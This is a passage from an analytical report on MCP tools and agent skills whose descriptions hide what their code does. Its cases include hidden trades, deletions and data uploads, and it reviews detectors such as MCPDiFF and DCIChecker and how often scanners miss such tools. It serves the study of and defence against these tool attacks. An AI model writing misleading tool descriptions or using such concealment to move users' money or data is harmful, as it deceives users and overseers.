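In the shop, cancelling a reservation is easy, but finding the right ones may not be. If the server makes every reservation under the same account, the agent's 30 look just like those of real customers. A log of the agent's calls would let the manager match the times of the checks to the times of the reservations, but lamps reserved by any retries missing from the log would stay reserved. Cancelling may also come too late for the customer who wanted 12, who may already have gone to another shop.

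Reversing the salary rise needs different evidence. A salary of £40,000 becomes £42,000 after the rise, and taking 5% off gives £39,900, because the cut applies to the larger figure. Dividing by 1.05 restores the original figure only if the user knows the exact statement and how many times the database ran it. If a payroll officer has corrected someone's salary in the meantime, the calculation will be wrong for that person. A copy of the old figures would be much more reliable. A full backup from the previous night would contain them, but restoring the whole database would also erase everything people had legitimately entered since.

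Permissions are simple to reset once somebody knows the original setting. Meyer's list function can undo its change because it saves the marker's position before moving it, and a tool could save a folder's permissions in the same way. But resetting them doesn't restore a file that another account deleted while the folder was open. A user can also delete the document tool's leftover files, but still won't know whether anyone read them first.

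How easily a user can reverse a change is a poor guide to how serious it is. Code that overwrites a record's last access time permanently destroys the previous value unless a log or backup has it, but hardly anyone would care. Opening a folder of client files to every account takes one command to reverse, but the company may still have to tell its clients.

Recovering deleted data usually requires a copy made beforehand. Zapier's *Vero MCP* lists a tool that deletes a user from Vero, an email service, with the warning "Deleted users are not recoverable." Someone who reads this before approving the call can export the user's history first. If a tool described as a lookup secretly deleted users, nobody would have a reason to make that copy.

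## Unauthorised financial actions

An unauthorised financial action occurs when a tool moves money or assets, or commits the user to pay, without the user's approval. Payment law defines "unauthorised" more narrowly, and that definition can determine who bears the loss.

Unauthorised financial actions often overlap with the other two harms, but they are a separate class mainly because someone else ends up with the money. A user can restore a deleted record from a backup without asking anyone, but a stranger who has bought the user's shares on an exchange has no duty to sell them back.

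### From share orders to metered charges

A tool can cost its user money in several ways, which differ mainly in when the user loses control of the money.

| Form | How a misleading description could hide it | When the user loses control of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A price checker also buys shares | When the order fills, often within seconds |
| Transfer | A balance checker also sends funds elsewhere | When the bank or exchange sends them |
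| Standing permission to spend | A savings calculator also sets up a monthly purchase | At each purchase, until someone cancels the plan |
| Purchase | A product search also checks out | When the shop takes payment, though it may accept a return |
| Hidden fee | A ticket tool adds its own booking charge | Together with the payment the user expected |
| Metered charge | A translation tool uses a service that bills for each request | Gradually, and usually on a later bill |

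Real servers openly offer tools for several of these actions. Glama's *submit_withdrawal* documents one that sends cryptocurrency out of an account on the MAX exchange. The agent must supply a withdrawal address ID, which it gets from another tool, so it can probably send funds only to addresses already saved in the account. That would limit what a hidden call could do, unless an attacker had already saved an address there.

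Standing permissions are harder to notice. Glama's *longbridge*, a page about the broker Longbridge's server, lists a tool called `dca_create`, which sets up a plan to invest every day, week or month. Creating a plan moves no money, so an agent that checked the balance immediately afterwards would find nothing wrong. If a tool described as a savings calculator secretly created a monthly plan, the first purchase might come weeks after the call, and the user might never connect the two.

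A tool description can leave out a fee without concealing it. Glama's *Submit Order*, which assesses the same broker's order tool, notes that the tool's description doesn't cover commission. This omission is probably harmless, because customers accept a broker's charges when they open an account. They would not have accepted a personal fee that a developer added to each order.

Metered charges are often too small to attract attention. If a document tool charges its user 2 cents a page, converting a single letter costs very little, but an agent that converts 300 pages a day will spend $180 in a 30-day month. A developer may miss this expense if they test the tool on only three pages.

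It seems sensible to treat a change to a pending order as a financial action too. Cancelling an order is a borderline case, because it neither moves money nor commits anyone to pay, but it can still lose the user money. Suppose a user holds 50 shares and has told the broker to sell them if the price falls to $90. If a tool cancels that instruction and the price drops to $70, the user is about $1,000 worse off than if the shares had sold at $90.

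### Why a trade is hard to take back

On the Longbridge server, `cancel_order` works only while an order is open and returns an error once the order has filled. During trading hours, an order to buy or sell at the market price usually fills within seconds, possibly before the agent has finished writing its answer. In the US, the shares and money are generally not formally exchanged until one business day later, but the customer can't cancel the trade in the meantime.

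The chance of getting money back depends on how it was sent. A cardholder can dispute a card payment with the bank. After a bank transfer, the sender may need the recipient's cooperation, unless the law requires a bank to refund the money. On most public blockchains, nobody can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer, so the sender must rely on the recipient to return it. A user can reverse a share sale only by buying the shares back at the new price.

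Unlike the other harms, financial losses can be counted. An account statement shows the amount and date of a loss, whereas a company may never learn who read a leaked contract. Users can also limit their financial losses in advance, for instance by keeping only $200 in an account that an agent can use. They cannot set a comparable numerical limit on how much privacy they lose through a document tool.

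### Which text leaves out longport-mcp's trading functions?

Li and colleagues use the server longport-mcp as their example of a hidden financial transaction. LongPort is a broker whose OpenAPI lets customers' programs fetch prices and place trades. According to the researchers, the server is advertised as providing access to this interface, but its documentation omits "critical transaction functions such as submit_order and cancel_order". They conclude that it could carry out real trades without the user's explicit awareness. They don't quote the documentation or identify the file.

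The claim is hard to accept as it stands, given the broker's own README for the server, which Archestra's *LongPort MCP* reproduces. The README's opening line mentions "trading capabilities", and the first feature listed is creating, amending and cancelling orders. In one sample prompt, the user asks the AI to check their shares and, if they have moved by more than 3%, to sell or buy a third at the market price. According to the README, starting the server with `--readonly` prevents it from submitting orders.

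That README doesn't contain the exact names `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. If Li and colleagues meant only this, they were right, but nobody who read the page would think the server couldn't trade.

It seems unlikely that the broker added the trading features to the README after the researchers collected their sample. Ecosyste.ms' *LongPort OpenAPI SDK* preserves the same repository's main README as it stood in April 2025, ten months before the paper appeared, and that version lists the same trading functions in the same words. However, the list describes the OpenAPI as a whole. The line about the MCP server, further down, reads only "An MCP server implementation for LongPort OpenAPI", so someone who read only that line would learn nothing about trading.

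MCP Market's *Longport* listing fits the researchers' account much better. It describes the program as a server for Longport OpenAPI and explains how applications connect to it and how to change its network address, but doesn't mention orders. Li and colleagues collected servers from MCP Market and two other marketplaces, but their program reads the files in a repository, such as the README, so they may not have included the listing itself in the comparison.

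There may also have been a second repository. The listing shows 4 GitHub stars, while the official repository had 185 in April 2025. The listing could therefore refer to an early, separate version of the server with a much shorter README. If the researchers examined that version, their claim could be correct, but the published evidence doesn't show whether they did.

A package with the same name, documented in PyPI's *Longport MCP Server*, adds to the confusion. It appears to be an independent developer's work. Its summary describes it as a trading server, and its Chinese README lists 41 tools, including `place_order`, `cancel_order` and `schedule_trade`. This is probably not what Li and colleagues read.

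| Text | Likely reader | Does it disclose trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Official README for the server | Someone installing it from the repository | Yes, as the first feature |
| Main README of the official repository | A developer choosing a software kit | Yes for the OpenAPI, but not in the server's own line |
| Listing on MCP Market | Someone browsing for a server | No |
| README of the package on PyPI | Someone installing that package | Yes, tool by tool |

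At most, the trading functions were hidden from people who chose the server based on a catalogue entry or a short README. They were probably not hidden from the model, because the name `submit_order` is hard to misread. The broker's later server describes its `submit_order` tool as "Submit a buy/sell order" and marks it as destructive, but this is only indirect evidence because Ecosyste.ms dates that server's repository to April 2026, after the paper.

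A user who doesn't know that a server can trade may connect an account with trading permission when a price feed would be enough, or tell the host to allow every call. The README's ordinary settings for code editors leave out `--readonly`, so the server can trade unless the user adds that option. In its current documentation, LongPort advises customers to approve only the permissions they need, start with read-only tools, and tell the AI to ask for confirmation before placing orders. Telling the AI to ask first may help, but only if the model follows the instruction.

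Li and colleagues also warn that attackers could trade through the server if its authorisation were weak or missing. The README describes how to run the server so that other programs can connect over a network, using the broker keys the user has already supplied. It doesn't mention a separate login for those programs. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect, but the user can change the address. Opening the server to a wider network without adding a login would be a serious risk, even if the tool descriptions were accurate.

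The PyPI package shows that a cautious default can give little protection. Its sample settings start in paper mode, where trades use pretend money, but they also include the keys to the real account. The agent can switch between paper and real trading by calling `switch_account_mode`. According to the README, switching shows a warning, but a warning in a tool's result goes to the model, and the user may not see it until after the next order. Users who only want to practise trading would do better to leave out the real keys.

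### The approval that never comes

Shi and colleagues describe a stronger case, the order tool for MAX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by MaiCoin. The false statement that the user will be asked for approval is in the tool's description itself, so it reaches the model, which may submit an order as if the user still had to approve it.

A model might also read "requires explicit user approval" as an instruction to get the approval itself, and ask the user in the conversation before calling the tool. In that case the false description would protect the user. It isn't known which reading is more common. A developer could remove the ambiguity by writing "Ask the user before calling this tool. It places the order immediately."

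The researchers label the case as both overclaimed functionality and state mutation. The first label fits, but the second is debatable because the description discloses that the tool places orders, and the first label already covers the missing safeguard.

They don't name the server, and at least three public ones connect agents to MAX. None of their published texts makes the promise:

- Ecosyste.ms' *MaiCoin MAX Exchange MCP Server* preserves a short README that lists `submit_order` without mentioning approval.
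- Glama's *submit_order* shows a description from another developer, in Chinese, that simply offers to submit a buy or sell order.
- Glama's *max-mcp* covers a third server, which places orders only when the user has enabled trading and warns that its trading tools "move real funds".

The first of these could still be the server in question, because a README is not a tool description. One of the server's two sample settings registers it as "yfmcp", a name apparently left over from another project. Since "yf" is a common abbreviation for Yahoo Finance, a user who copied that one would have a program that can spend their cryptocurrency listed under a name that suggests share prices.

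Kraken, another cryptocurrency exchange, documents a server that does ask the user to approve every order, withdrawal and transfer. It asks during the call, which goes ahead only if the user agrees. But Kraken warns on the same page that some applications can't display these requests, so their users get no prompt from the server. A description that promised approval would therefore be true only in some applications, even though the server's code is the same in all of them.

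### A portfolio calculator that trades

In this invented example, a user's $10,000 brokerage account holds 70 shares of a stock fund at $100 each and 60 shares of a bond fund at $50 each. The user is considering moving from this 70/30 split to 60/40 and asks an agent which trades that would take. The agent finds a tool described as "Calculate the trades needed to reach a target allocation" and calls it.

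The tool returns the right answer, which is to sell 10 shares of the stock fund and buy 20 of the bond fund, but it also places both orders.

Each trade costs a little. The stock fund sells for $99.90 a share, slightly below its quoted price, and the bond fund costs $50.05, slightly above its own. The broker charges $3 per order.

- The sale brings in 10 × $99.90 − $3 = $996.
- The purchase costs 20 × $50.05 + $3 = $1,004.

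The two trades therefore cost the user $8, paid from a small cash balance held alongside the $10,000. If the user paid $60 a share for the stock fund, the sale also produces a taxable gain of $996 − $600 = $396. At a rate of 15%, the user owes $59.40 in tax.

Now suppose the user asks in the evening, when the exchange is closed. The broker, which lets customers buy before their sales have gone through, accepts the orders and holds them until morning. The tool's reply gets lost, so the host repeats the call. The code still finds holdings of 70 and 60 shares, because nothing has traded yet, so it works out the same two trades and places them again. In the morning all four orders fill, and the user has a 50/50 portfolio.

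The user may then make things worse by following the agent's advice to sell 10 shares and buy 20. Their account still showed a 70/30 split that evening. If they entered the trades by hand, they would have a 40/60 split the next morning, the reverse of their target.

| What happens | Stock fund shares | Bond fund shares | Split | Trading costs | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool only calculates | 70 | 60 | 70/30 | $0 | $0 |
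| The tool places the trades once | 60 | 80 | 60/40 | $8 | $59.40 |
| The host retries while the orders are pending | 50 | 100 | 50/50 | $16 | $118.80 |
| The host retries and the user follows the advice | 40 | 120 | 40/60 | $24 | $178.20 |

A retry the next afternoon would have done no harm, because the account would already have been at 60/40, with nothing left to trade. The tool is thus idempotent only after its orders have filled. A developer who tested it during trading hours, when orders fill almost at once, might never see the fault.

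The agent has no reason to be suspicious either. Both calculations produce the same correct answer, which seems to confirm that nothing is wrong. The agent would have to list the account's pending orders to discover the problem, and it is unlikely to do that after using a calculator.

Exchanges offer some protection against duplicate orders. The second MAX server's order tool accepts an optional custom order ID, which Glama describes as being for this purpose. The protection would work for the portfolio tool only if its repeated orders had the same IDs as the originals.

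The size of the loss depends on what the user would have done otherwise. A user who was about to make the trades anyway loses nothing from a single call, while one who was just curious pays about $8 more to reverse them, for a total of $16. In a taxable US account, buying the shares back doesn't cancel the gain, though some of the tax may only be due earlier, since the user would have owed something on those shares whenever they sold them.

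Price movements can easily outweigh these costs. After the retry, the user holds 20 fewer shares of the stock fund than before. If the fund rises by 10% before they notice, they miss a $200 gain, and if it falls by 10%, they avoid a $200 loss. The trades are unauthorised either way, though users who benefit are less likely to complain.

### What "unauthorised" means in law

In the US, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. It limits consumers' liability for such transfers if they report the problem in time. Credit cards come under separate rules.

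The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access to the account, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or colleague who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers. But if the person obtained the card or code by fraud or robbery, the transfer is unauthorised.

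For tools, this could make the developer's intent decisive. Suppose a user connects a bank account to a budgeting server, and a careless coding error makes it pay a bill twice. The server is rather like the colleague who went too far, and the user may have to bear the loss or recover it from whoever received the money. If the developer instead wrote the description as a trick to get access to the account, the user has a better argument that the transfer was unauthorised, even though the debit looks the same on the statement.

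It is far from clear that the analogy holds. A tool is not a person, so a court would first have to decide whether the user, acting through software, or the developer initiated the payment. It might also have to decide whether an access token counts as a means of access that the user handed over, and how misleading a description must be before it amounts to fraud. The regulation's wording predates AI agents and doesn't settle these questions.

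Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payment provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment quickly. A record that someone used the payer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the payer consented.

This seems to favour a user whose balance checker made a payment, because they never consented to any payment. However, the payer gives consent in the form agreed with the provider, so a bank could argue that its terms treat any request with a valid token as consent. The user would reply that they gave the token for checking balances. The token's permissions would then matter a great deal. A token that covered only account information would support the user, but the bank should have rejected a payment made with it.

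Share orders mostly fall outside these rules. Regulation E excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. In the UK and the EU, investment law and the customer's agreement with the broker govern an instruction to sell shares, even if a payment follows. Rules against unauthorised trading mainly target brokers who trade without their customers' permission, but in the portfolio example the broker carried out an order that came with a valid key. The user probably has a better claim against the tool's developer, but the developer may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

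### Signed payment mandates

The payments industry has been working on a way to prove what a user agreed to. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases that agents make. Its central idea is the mandate, a cryptographically signed statement of what the user has approved. A shop or payment company can check the signature to confirm who approved the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

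The version Google announced had three mandates. A user who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price. The bank or card network receives a payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part in the purchase.

Suppose a user signs a cart mandate for headphones at $80, and a shopping tool quietly adds a $15 warranty. The total of $95 doesn't match the signed cart, so the payment should fail. A retry should fail too if the shop accepts each mandate only once. An intent mandate gives the agent more freedom, which leaves more room for unauthorised charges. If the user had signed one for headphones at up to $100, the warranty might get through unless the conditions ruled out extras.

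A signature also proves only that the user signed. If the cart approval screen shows text supplied by a tool, the user may misunderstand what they are signing. The program that asks for the signature should therefore display the items and price from the mandate itself.

Mandates don't help where the company receiving the request doesn't ask for one. A broker that accepts any order with a valid key would carry out the portfolio tool's trades, even if shops require mandates. A metered service with the user's card on file would likewise keep billing for each request. A broker could instead require the user's signature on each specific order, such as a single sale of 10 shares in a named company. It would then reject the portfolio tool's order because the user hadn't signed it, and the rejection would reveal that the tool had tried to trade.

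### Tracing a loss to a tool

Neither the longport-mcp case nor the MAX case includes a customer who lost money.

An investigator would need four things to connect a real loss to a misleading description: the user's request, the agent's record of its calls, the broker's or bank's record of the transaction, and the code that ran at the time. The code may be impossible to get if it ran on a remote server. The broker's record alone is little help. In the portfolio example, it would show two sales of 10 shares, half a minute apart, each made with the customer's own key, just as it would if the customer had placed the same order twice by mistake.

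Small unauthorised charges may never be investigated. A developer who hides a fee of $3 a month in a tool with 1,000 users collects $3,000 a month, while each user sees only a minor charge on a statement and may assume they once agreed to it.

Reported losses from malicious tools can also mix two different events. A tool might make a concealed payment itself, or it might steal a key that a thief later uses to empty the account. In the second case, the tool performs an undocumented privileged operation and the thief makes the payment. A spending limit on the agent would stop the concealed payment, but not a thief who uses the key directly.

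## How mismatches are found and how common they are

If a tool's source code is public, a reviewer can compare the code with the description before anyone installs the tool. Reading thousands of tools by hand would take too long, so researchers have written programs that do most of the comparison automatically.

### Earlier work on Android apps

Long before MCP existed, researchers were comparing what Android apps claimed to do with what they actually did. An app's store page describes its purpose, and the app must request permission to use things such as the camera or the contact list. A torch app that asks for the contact list looks suspicious because nothing in its description explains the request.

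Shi and colleagues cite a 2013 system that examined how apps used their permissions. Li and colleagues cite AutoCog, which in 2014 measured how well apps' descriptions reflected their permissions. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) mentions another early method, which grouped apps by advertised topic and checked whether their use of the phone's functions fitted that topic.

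Comparing a description with actual behaviour is easier for Android apps than for MCP tools. Android permissions form a fixed list that the operating system enforces, so a researcher knows in advance which behaviours the description should explain. MCP tools have no such list, so a program has to work out the meaning of both the free-text description and the code, which can do anything its permissions allow. Recent studies use language models for this, which makes large surveys practical but introduces errors.

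### How MCPDiFF compares a server with its README

Li and colleagues built MCPDiFF, a three-stage program that compares all of a server's code with the documents in its repository.

1. It parses the source code and works out which functions call which others. Any function that no other function calls counts as an entry point. From each entry point the program follows the calls downwards to build a call chain, which contains the function and everything it relies on.
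2. A language model summarises what each chain does. It also extracts the features that the README, the manifest (a file describing the package) and similar documents claim.
3. The program turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares the two sets of vectors. It then calculates a coverage score, which is roughly the share of the code's features that also appear in the documents.

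The call chains matter because a short function can do much more through the helpers it calls. If `query_user_profile` called a helper named `finish()` that deleted the record, a program that checked only the first function would miss the deletion.

The third stage seems the weakest. "Read a user's profile" and "update a user's profile" share a subject and most of their words, so their vectors may be close together, even though the difference between reading and updating is what matters here. Li and colleagues don't report how similar two vectors must be to count as a match. They also don't report checking a sample of the results by hand, so the program's error rate is unknown.

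MCPDiFF also ignores features that are documented but missing from the code, because the researchers were looking for concealed behaviour. It would therefore overlook a missing safeguard, such as the confirmation promised in the MAX order tool's description.

The researchers ran the program on 10,240 servers:

| Match level | Agreement between documents and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
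| Full | Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The partial and rare matches together make 1,393 servers, or 13.6%, which Li and colleagues report as "around 13%".

### What the 13% counts

Li and colleagues write that the mismatches on these servers can enable undocumented privileged operations, hidden state changes or unauthorised financial actions. They give one example of each: `killtree`, `updateUser` and the trading functions of longport-mcp. They don't count how many of the 1,393 servers contain anything similar. That number can't be worked out from the coverage score, because an undocumented function that formats dates lowers the score as much as one that deletes accounts.

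MCPDiFF also compares the code with the README and similar files rather than the descriptions the model sees. Its entry points can include test scripts and leftover helpers as well as tools.

Three invented servers show how far the score can be from the danger:

| Server | What the README leaves out | Coverage | Match level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmless tools, each with an accurate description | Five of the tools | 50% | Partial |
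| Twenty tools | One tool, which deletes accounts | 95% | Mostly |
| One email tool that copies every message to its developer | Only the copying | Up to 100% | Possibly full |

The first server would be among the 13%, although it never misleads an agent. The third server does what postmark-mcp did, but its README would match perfectly if the language model summarised the server's code as "sends an email".

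If the summaries and vectors are reasonably accurate, the result suggests that the documents for about 13% of servers leave out a substantial part of what the code does. This is useful to anyone who chooses servers by their READMEs, but the 13% is not a rate of dangerous tools, and that rate could be higher or lower.

### Are popular servers safer?

Li and colleagues also sorted the servers by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The last column below is the sum of the partial and rare matches.

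| GitHub stars | Servers | Full match | Partial match | Rare match | Partial or rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 7,858 | 53.5% | 793 | 277 | 13.6% |
| 10–99 | 1,874 | 47.7% | 227 | 32 | 13.8% |
| 100–999 | 404 | 44.1% | 35 | 3 | 9.4% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 86 | 29.1% | 19 | 2 | 24.4% |
| 10,000 or more | 19 | 21.1% | 5 | 0 | 26.3% |

The researchers conclude that severe mismatches largely disappear among highly popular tools. None of the 19 servers with 10,000 stars or more was a rare match, but if popularity made no difference and each server had the overall 3.1% chance of being one, a group of 19 would contain none about 55% of the time. The researchers also write that rare matches make up no more than 1.7% of any group above the lowest, but their table shows 2 out of 86, or 2.3%, in one of those groups.

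However, partial or rare matches were more common among popular servers. They made up 26 of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 stars (24.8%), compared with 13.5% of the rest. The difference probably has more to do with the size of the projects than the honesty of their developers. Popular projects tend to have more code, and few developers list every function of a large program in its README. Comparing servers with similar numbers of functions would test this explanation, but the study doesn't do so.

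The share of partial and rare matches also varied by marketplace, at 22.3% of the servers from MCP Market, 13.6% of those from Smithery and 11.3% of those from MCP World. The three marketplace totals add up to 12,721, which is more than the number of distinct servers, so some servers appear in more than one marketplace. MCP Market's share may be higher because it lists larger servers or ones with shorter READMEs, so the difference doesn't show that it attracts dishonest developers.

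### How DCIChecker compares a tool with its description

Shi and colleagues designed their program, DCIChecker, to compare each tool's description with the tool's code. This comparison is much closer to what an agent needs to know. The program covers all seven subtypes of mismatch, including overclaiming.

It first searches a server's Python code for the four usual ways of registering a tool, and recovers each tool's name, schema, description and main function. It then assembles what the researchers call a code bundle, which has three parts:

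- the tool's main function
- the project's own functions that it calls, followed down to a depth of three
- a list of sensitive calls, such as network requests and reads of environment variables, with their arguments where the code fixes them in advance

For the PDF converter that claims to work locally, the bundle should include the crucial line that uploads the file, even if the developer put it in a helper function.

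The limit of three levels seems reasonable. The researchers measured the call chains of 9,975 tools, and about 85% went no deeper than two levels. At the third level, only 4.7% of the further calls led to more of the project's own code, while 43.3% led to outside libraries, which the program doesn't open.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the bundle. Language models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so the program prompts the model twice, once for evidence that the description and code are consistent (the direct prompt) and once for evidence that they are not (the reverse prompt). If both prompts produce the same label, the program accepts it. If the labels differ, the program gives the model both explanations in a third prompt and has it settle the disagreement.

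### Why one question isn't enough

Shi and colleagues tested this design on 400 real tools, 200 drawn at random from those DCIChecker had flagged as mismatched and 200 from those it had cleared. Two of the researchers judged each tool by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They found 197 real mismatches.

The published rates imply the following counts:

| Method | Tools flagged | Real mismatches found | False alarms | Share of the 197 found |
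|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 97 | 93 | 4 | 47% |
| Reverse prompt only | 250 | 197 | 53 | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 8 | 97% |

The direct prompt alone missed more than half of the real mismatches. It had the model look for agreement, and the model usually found some because a tool with a hidden side effect often does its stated job as well. The reverse prompt missed no mismatches, but one in five of the tools it flagged didn't have one. The two prompts gave different answers for 153 tools, and arbitration gave the right answer for 144 of them.

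The researchers also tested the program on 280 constructed mismatches, 40 for each subtype, together with the 280 consistent originals. A language model wrote the mismatches and an expert picked the best versions. The direct prompt alone found 92% of them, nearly twice its rate on real tools. Real mismatches therefore seem considerably harder to spot than constructed ones, and a detector that has passed tests only on constructed mismatches may do much worse in practice.

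The formal definition of hidden state mutations covers any undisclosed lasting change, but the prompts define the subtype as a permanent change "when description implies read-only". The description "Add an appointment" doesn't imply that a tool only reads data. If the tool's code also deleted whatever was already in that slot, the model might not report a state mutation, though it could still report undeclared functionality.

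### One described tool in nine

The researchers took their sample from an earlier study of MCP marketplaces and kept only the servers written in Python. The program extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. 2,170 of the tools had no description, which left 17,030 to check.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as mismatched. Shi and colleagues emphasise that this is 9.93% of all the tools, but it is 11.2% of those that had a description to check. DCIChecker flagged at least one tool on 775 of the servers (35.0%).

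Of the 775 servers, 183 had three or more flagged tools each, and together these accounted for 60.3% of all flagged tools. The published counts imply that another 427 servers had only one. A user who installs a server with a single faulty tool may never call that tool, so the 35% figure overstates how many servers would cause trouble in ordinary use.

Undeclared side effects (state mutation, data leakage and resource overconsumption) accounted for 24.8% of the mismatches. They affected about 470 tools, or 2.8% of the tools with descriptions. Overclaiming was the largest subtype, at 35.4%. Undeclared functionality, misclaimed functionality and ambiguous descriptions together made up the remaining 39.8%.

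The figure of 470 isn't a count of the three harms. It includes tools that only use too much disk space, and it leaves out some harmful tools because the researchers assigned each tool to a single main subtype for this count. The tool that changed file permissions, for example, may have been counted only as undeclared functionality, and a tool that made a hidden purchase probably would be too. Neither this study nor Li and colleagues' reports how many tools take unauthorised financial actions.

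### How many mismatches did DCIChecker miss?

Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 real mismatches (97.46%) among 400 tools they checked by hand. DCIChecker had flagged half of those 400 tools, but it flagged only about one in nine in the full set. The test therefore gave far too little weight to the tools DCIChecker had cleared, which are where the missed mismatches are.

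The published counts allow a correction. The figures that follow are arithmetic from those counts, not results that Shi and colleagues report.

- Of 200 flagged tools, 8 were false alarms. If the same rate holds for all 1,907, about 1,831 of them are real mismatches.
- Of 200 cleared tools, 5 were mismatched after all. There were 17,030 − 1,907 = 15,123 cleared tools, so at the same rate the program missed about 378.
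- The total is then 1,831 + 378, or about 2,200 real mismatches.
- The share that DCIChecker found, known as its recall, is 1,831 ÷ 2,209, or about 83%.

Five missed mismatches in the test can lower the recall from 97% to 83% because each stands for about 76 cleared tools in the full set, whereas each flagged tool stands for fewer than ten.

The estimate also rests on only five cases. A standard 95% interval for 5 out of 200 is about 1.1% to 5.7%, which gives between 160 and 870 missed mismatches and a recall between 68% and 92%, all below the published figure. The calculation assumes that the human reviewers were always right.

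By this estimate, about 13% of the tools with descriptions were mismatched (range roughly 12% to 16%). Li and colleagues also found 13%, but this is a coincidence because they counted servers with incomplete documents.

The same correction makes arbitration look more valuable. Of the reverse prompt's 53 false alarms, 45 were among the cleared tools, and these represent about 3,400 false alarms in the full set. Used alone, that prompt would flag about 5,700 tools. Only about 39% of them would be real mismatches, so a marketplace that relied on it would send most of its warnings to developers who had done nothing wrong.

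### Comparison with other scanners

Shi and colleagues ran five other programs on the same mismatches. MCPDiFF had no public version they could run, so they reimplemented it from the published method. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield are security scanners for agent tools, while Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in ordinary code.

| Program | Constructed mismatches found (of 280) | Real mismatches found (of 197) |
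|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 263 (94%) | 192 (97%) |
| MCPDiFF, rewritten | 112 (40%) | 90 (46%) |
| Agent Scan | 69 (25%) | 50 (25%) |
| Bandit | 58 (21%) | 34 (17%) |
| Semgrep | 12 (4%) | 5 (3%) |
| MCP-Shield | 8 (3%) | 21 (11%) |

A clean report from one of the security scanners is little evidence that the tool descriptions are true, because developers built the scanners to find other problems.

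The last column favours DCIChecker, since 192 of the 197 mismatches were in the test only because DCIChecker had flagged them. A mismatch that only another program could find had little chance of being included. The constructed mismatches are a fairer test, although they follow the subtypes that DCIChecker's prompts describe.

MCPDiFF also does better on the kinds of mismatch that matter most for hidden effects. It found 38 of 40 constructed data leaks and 26 of 40 state mutations, but only 11 of 40 overclaims, which its designers chose to ignore. Bandit found 31 of the 40 leaks. It doesn't compare code with descriptions, so it was presumably flagging risky calls in the leaking code. It might give the same warnings about tools that disclose those calls, but the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for the other programs.

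### Newer counts, from 9% to 91%

Since these two studies, most new measurements have covered agent skills rather than MCP tools, and the results differ enormously. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a short description and longer instructions.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, looked only for security-relevant behaviour that the description doesn't cover, such as reading credentials or contacting outside services. They checked 4,556 skills that contain code, with human reviewers working independently, and confirmed such behaviour in 9.4%. In another 24.3%, the code was more specific than the description but stayed within its scope. For instance, a description might promise a summary report without naming the file the code writes. Counting those as mismatches too would raise the rate to 33.7%.

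In Wu and colleagues' study of 49,943 skills for the agent OpenClaw, 80.0% had at least one deviation. Counting skills with the same name separately and including deviations that fitted none of the study's groups raises the share to 91.0%. The researchers sorted behaviour into 29 capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and counted a deviation when a capability was declared but absent from the skill's behaviour, or present but undeclared. They took declared capabilities from the skill's metadata and treated the instructions in SKILL.md as part of its behaviour, whereas He and colleagues treated the whole SKILL.md file as the description. A skill whose instructions openly tell the agent to read a configuration file, but whose metadata doesn't mention this, could therefore have a deviation in the first study but not in the second.

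Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% of the deviations they classified to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. A program made these judgements from the skills' contents, using rules and a language model, so the percentages are better evidence of how suspicious the code looks than of what the developers intended.

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Human reviewers found inconsistencies in 259 of them (51.8%). The researchers then added 133 packages from a collection made for testing attacks, many of them deliberately malicious, and found 442 separate inconsistencies in the combined set. Of these, 218 were promises that the code didn't keep, 183 were direct contradictions, and only 41 were undeclared behaviour. As with MCP tools, descriptions mislead people more often by promising too much than by leaving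 something out.

*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* reports an inconsistency rate of 67.4% for 488 skills from GitHub, but this figure is almost no use for estimating how common hidden effects are. It includes documents that contradict each other and skills that assume the wrong software version. The researchers regarded undocumented capabilities as typically harmless and left them out by default, so only 1 of the 1,022 inconsistencies was an undocumented capability.

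| Study | What counts as a mismatch | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Security behaviour outside the description's scope | 4,556 skills with code | 9.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | A tool's description and code disagree | 17,030 described MCP tools | 11.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Documents and code agree on less than 80% of features | 10,240 MCP servers | 13.6% |
| Meng and colleagues | A broken promise, a contradiction or undeclared behaviour | 500 popular skills | 51.8% |
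| *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* | Documents, code or environment conflict | 488 skills from GitHub | 67.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | A capability is declared but unused, or used but undeclared | 49,943 skills | 80.0% or 91.0% |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The most relevant to harms that arise when a description leaves something out are He and colleagues' 9.4% for skills and the 2.8% of MCP tools with undeclared side effects. These two aren't directly comparable either, because a skill can contain several scripts while a tool usually does one job.

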